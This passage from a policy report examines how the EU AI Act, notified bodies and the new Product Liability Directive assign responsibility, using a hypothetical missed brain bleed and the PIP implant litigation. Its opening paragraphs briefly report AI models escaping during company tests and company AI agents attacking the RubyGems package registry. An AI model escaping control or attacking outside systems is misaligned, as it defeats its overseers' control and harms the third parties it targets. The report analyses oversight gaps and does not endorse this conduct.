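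The legal basis is also uncertain. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests when the models escaped. The Commission could argue that a company already selling such models in the EU must also assess their risks during internal testing. That argument is easier to make if the escaped models, or close relatives of them, were already on the market. If the exemption does apply, the Act would not cover incidents of this kind, however many inspectors the Office had.

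Most of the Office's formal information still comes from the companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it does not enforce the AI Act.

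On 11 September, outside researchers published an account of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The target of such an attack can compare its own server logs with what the company reported. The AI Office could help by publishing the date, the target and a short description of every serious incident that companies report to it. If an organisation had been attacked and the attack was not on the list, it could then tell the Office, which launched a complaint tool this year.

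## Who answers when a certified product causes harm

Suppose in 2029 a hospital uses certified software to flag suspected bleeding on head scans. The software caught 190 of 200 bleeds in its test. But this hospital has a large neurosurgery department, and 30% of its patients with new bleeding have a metal clip in the skull from an earlier operation, compared with 2% in the test. One night the software misses a small bleed beside a clip. The scan stays at the bottom of the radiologist's queue for five hours, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

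The test result can be accurate even if the software performs worse at this hospital. If the software catches 95.5% of bleeds in patients without clips and 70% in patients with them, it catches 95% in the test population but only about 88% at this hospital. The test included only four patients with clips, and at a 70% detection rate the software would have about a one in four chance of catching all four bleeds.

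The provider built the product on an image model from another company. That supplier had deleted scans distorted by metal from its training data, because they looked like errors. Eight parties had some chance to prevent the harm:

| Who | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Standards committee (JTC 21) | That accuracy varies between groups of patients | Required separate results for important groups |
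| Commission | What the standard left open | Refused to cite it |
| Device authorities (MDCG) | That tests should represent the intended patients | Written guidance on how many patients of each kind a test needs |
| Notified body | That the test included four patients with clips | Limited the certificate to patients without clips |
| Provider | The same, and any complaints from other hospitals | Tested more such patients, or warned hospitals |
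| Model supplier | That it had deleted the distorted scans | Told the provider |
| Hospital | That many of its patients had clips | Tried the software on its own old scans first |
| Inspectorate | Whatever incident reports had reached it | Tested the software and ordered a correction |

The supplier knew about the deleted scans, the provider about the four patients and the hospital about its own patients, but nobody knew all three.

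### Duties along the supply chain

Article 25 of the AI Act is meant to get such knowledge to the provider. The provider and its supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and these must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

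An inspector can check whether the agreement exists, but the agreement may not have required the supplier to mention the deleted scans if the provider didn't think to ask about them.

The duty is more specific when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general image-recognition program to read brain scans. That company becomes the provider, and the original provider must give it technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing.

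But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of free, open-source components also don't have to make a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. In either case, the new provider is responsible for a system about which it can't demand information, so its best protection is to choose a different supplier.

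Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the software's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. As far as the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the software's purpose. It can't choose its patients, but it can stop relying on the software for those with clips. If the instructions didn't mention clips, though, an inspector would struggle to show that the hospital broke the Act.

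A more careful hospital might retrain the software on its own scans. That could count as a substantial modification, which would make the hospital the provider and give it all the provider's duties. The Act therefore gives hospitals a reason to keep using software that fits their scans poorly instead of retraining it. They can still test the software without changing it and send the results to the provider.

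These two articles will apply to the software only if medical devices stay in Section A. The pending device reform would move them out.

### *Schmitt*: what a notified body owes to patients

The law on notified bodies' liability comes mostly from litigation over PIP breast implants. PIP, a French company, filled the implants with a cheap, undeclared gel while TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP went bankrupt in 2010. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, describes how women then sued PIP's insurer, doctors, clinics, the national health agency and TÜV.

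One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she couldn't prove that her own implants contained the cheap gel. The appeal court held that certification serves to get products onto the market, so TÜV owed patients nothing. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the device directive required.

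The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that the directive imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to act with "all due diligence", and once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps.

The European Court of Justice disagreed with the German appeal court and held that the notified body's work is meant to protect patients. But whether a negligent body has to pay them depends on national law. National courts must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones, or make them practically impossible to win.

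National courts reached opposite results because liability was left to national law. Germany's highest civil court accepted in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body, but no claimant won there. The regional court in Darmstadt dismissed the last German claim in September 2023, according to EuropaWire (2023). TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

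### The French cases

A lower court in France found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned this in 2015, and hundreds of women had to pay back their damages, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, then quashed the 2015 ruling. In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV liable in a different group of cases. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called this the first such finding by an appeal court.

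The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) summarises the evidence that the criminal investigation found in PIP's purchasing records. PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

TÜV objected that comparing the amount of gel with the number of implants was complex, that nobody would do it without a reason for suspicion, and that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than others until 2009. The court found that the mismatch was itself an obvious anomaly and should have led to a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the cheap gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

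The investigators found that PIP had deleted the records of its unapproved gel purchases but left those of its approved gel purchases unchanged. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen had written instead that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal, which would have given TÜV a much better excuse.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV and its French subsidiary had been negligent, but quashed other parts of the Aix court's judgment. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have revealed it. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, the Cour de cassation also rejected a Paris court's start date of September 2006, which had excluded several hundred women. It sent the cases to the appeal court in Lyon. If Lyon decides that TÜV's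 fault began in November 2004, women who received their implants earlier may get nothing from TÜV.

The payments are modest. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The latest known award seems to be the one reported in Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*. It went to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, and works out at a little over €16,500 each. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* had already noted that any ruling from Lyon could return to the Cour de cassation.

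The notified body's liability in the brain-scan case would probably depend on what the provider's file contained. A file with separate results for patients with clips would have shown that there were only four, and an assessor who ignored this might be negligent. A file with only the total, 190 of 200, would have given no warning. Unless a standard requires results for each group, the duty to be alert therefore protects patients least when the documentation is thinnest.

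When a duty is specific, a court does not have to decide whether the notified body should have been suspicious. The MDR makes unannounced audits compulsory, so a court can ask whether the body carried them out. If the device reform limits those audits, patients will lose both the audits and the ability to argue in court that the notified body skipped them.

### Insurance

The old device directive required notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state took on their liability. Article 31 of the AI Act keeps this rule and requires "appropriate" cover, but sets no minimum amount. A fraud as large as PIP's would strain any policy. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at 400,000, and if each won €16,500, compensation would total €6.6 billion.

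Device makers also need financial cover, in proportion to the device's risk and the firm's size. PIP's policy with Allianz covered only harm that occurred in France. A German woman challenged this limit, but in 2020 the Court of Justice held that she could not rely on the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality. Before buying the brain-scan software, a hospital could ask the provider how much its insurance pays per claim, and in which countries.

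### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The patient's easiest claim is against the provider, which is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. The 1985 directive, which still governs earlier products, left room for dispute over whether it covered software.

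The patient must still prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. The directive helps her in three ways:

1. **Disclosure.** If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This could include the test results and the notified body's report to the provider.
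2. **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the provider fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. **Technical complexity.** If proof is still excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The provider can contest each presumption. It would probably first argue that no software catches every bleed, so one miss doesn't prove a defect. That is right, so the decisive evidence is the software's result for patients with clips. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court considers the instructions when judging this. A clear warning about clips would therefore shift much of the blame to the hospital. If the provider omitted information on patient groups that Article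 13 of the AI Act requires, the patient could rely on the presumption of a defect.

The provider might also blame the radiologist who opened the scan too late. Under the directive, a company can't reduce what it owes the patient even if someone else contributed to the harm. The provider may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital later.

The certificate is not a defence either. A company is not liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but harmonised standards are voluntary, and no law required the provider to test only four patients with clips. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would fail here because radiologists have long known that metal distorts scans.

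If the model the provider bought was itself defective, the patient can claim the full amount from the supplier as well as from the provider. The supplier could reply that its model worked as described and that the provider chose an unsuitable use for it.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A large bleed can cause brain damage even when a doctor sees it at once, so the patient needs evidence that the five-hour delay made a difference. When science can't settle the question, French judges can presume a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, as in the vaccine cases described in Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

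All of this assumes the patient knows software was involved. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a system with an Annex III use helps make decisions about them, and gives those people a right to an explanation. Neither rule covers medical devices as such. The patient could argue that software which reorders an emergency queue is a patient triage system, which Annex III does list. Otherwise she depends on the hospital's records and on what her doctors tell her.

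### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover income lost by someone whom a CV-sorting tool wrongly rejected, unless the rejection also caused one of these harms.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

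The rejected applicant can still rely on EU anti-discrimination law, under which an employer must disprove discrimination once she presents facts that suggest it, but those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or why, although a refusal to answer could count against the employer. The withdrawn directive would have helped her get such facts. It would also have helped with claims against the hospital, which is not liable under the product directive if it only used the software.

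### The committee and the authorities

Neither liability law names standards committees or public authorities. A patient who sued CEN or CENELEC would have to persuade a national court that it owed her a duty of care. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that it can interpret harmonised standards, but that doesn't make the bodies that write them liable for damages.

Someone who sues the Commission must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects people like them. If the Commission cited a standard that did not require separate results for patient groups, that would hardly qualify, because the AI Act asks only for "appropriate" accuracy. That vague requirement also made the provider hard to inspect.

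The Commission comes closer to being responsible for one group of products. Under the 2026 amendments, it must carry out the outside assessment of certain systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a face-recognition system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It must entrust this work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. A person harmed by such a system could argue that the notified body's negligence was the Commission's own.

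National authorities are also difficult to sue. In 2004 the Court of Justice ruled that EU banking law gave savers no right to compensation for poor supervision of their bank. The authorities may be more useful to the patient as a source of evidence. If a device authority has reason to believe that a device caused harm, the MDR requires it to help the injured patient obtain the maker's documentation on request, subject to data protection and intellectual property rights.

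### Four kinds of supervisor

The 2026 amendments also settled which authority supervises which AI system:

| Supervisor | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other systems, including all products under Annex I and AI for critical infrastructure |
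| Financial supervisors | High-risk AI that banks and insurers provide or use for their financial services |
| Fundamental rights bodies | No AI systems of their own, but respect for rights, with access to documents |

The national device authority still supervises the brain-scan software even if the software runs on the provider's own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise the model.

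When a credit-scoring system causes harm, it could be unclear who should answer for it. Suppose a company develops a general-purpose model and sells a scoring system built on it. A bank uses the system, which turns down reliable borrowers of foreign origin more often than other reliable borrowers. The AI Office supervises the company, because the exception for finance covers only systems that financial institutions provide, while the financial supervisor is responsible for the bank. The company can blame the cut-off score that the bank chose, the bank can blame the scores, and each supervisor has direct access to only one side's records.

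The national equality body may be the first to suspect discrimination. Before July 2026, the Act let such bodies request documents from companies directly. Now they must go through the "relevant market surveillance authority", although they keep any powers under other laws. The financial supervisor won't normally hold the company's file. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for this company, so the request should probably go there, but the article on rights bodies doesn't mention the AI Office.

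A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a suspected breach if it gives well-founded reasons, but the best evidence may be in the file, which the authority doesn't have. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. It must publish decisions that find a breach, accept commitments or close a case, but it doesn't have to publish a refusal to open one.

The authorities have a duty to cooperate, so a determined official could bring the two halves together. The borrower is worse off than the patient because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover her financial loss. She can ask the bank for an explanation and sue for discrimination. As a simple safeguard, the authority that first receives a complaint could keep it until another authority accepts it in writing.

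### Many hands, one provider

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued that individuals are still responsible for what they contributed, although ignorance or compulsion can excuse them.

Everyone would plead ignorance to excuse the missed bleed. The supplier didn't know the model would read scans of neurosurgery patients, and the notified body didn't know where the provider would sell the software. This excuse is weaker for anyone who could easily have asked. The provider could have asked the supplier what it had deleted and the hospital which patients it treated.

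Under EU law, the provider always remains liable, whoever else was involved. The AI Act makes the provider responsible even if another company developed the system. This protects a physically injured patient well even when several companies share responsibility, because she can sue one of them for the whole amount and the others can argue about their shares without her.

Making the provider liable doesn't compensate victims if the provider has no money, as with the breast implant maker PIP. The new Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up compensation funds for such cases but doesn't require them to. The directive also doesn't cover the losses of borrowers and job applicants.

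Even when the provider pays, nobody may find out what went wrong. In a 1996 article about software, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned against confusing compensation with accountability. If the provider settles confidentially with the patient, the supplier can go on deleting distorted scans, and JTC 21 never learns that its clause was too weak.

In 2007 the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. By that definition, the provider is accountable to the court, and a notified body is accountable to the authority that designated it and, in France at least, to patients. The committee's members explain their choices mainly to each other and to Commission officials.

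Verbruggen and van Leeuwen see *Schmitt* and *James Elliott* as part of a trend in which the Court of Justice gradually subjects private standard-setters and certifiers to basic principles of EU law. They think this strengthens public accountability but also challenges how these bodies govern themselves. The process is slow. In the French cases, the first appeal ruling against TÜV came 11 years after the fraud ended.

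The legal scholar Colin Scott argued in 2000 that when forms of accountability overlap, one can catch what another misses. If four checkers each have a 50% chance of noticing the problem with clips, and each looks at different evidence, there is a 6% chance that all four will miss it. But if all four read the same summary, "190 of 200", they will probably all miss it. The notified body and the inspectorate both start from the provider's file, so a second check adds little unless it tests the software on other patients.

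After an aircraft accident in the EU, independent investigators look for the causes without assigning blame, and publish a report. A similar body for serious harm from AI could question the supplier, the provider and the hospital in the same week, and connect the deleted scans, the four test patients and the hospital's many patients with clips. Companies might speak more openly to investigators who can't make them pay. The investigators would need legal power to demand documents from all three, and the published report would have to leave out the patient's identity. The report would also give JTC 21 a case to use in its next edition of the standard.
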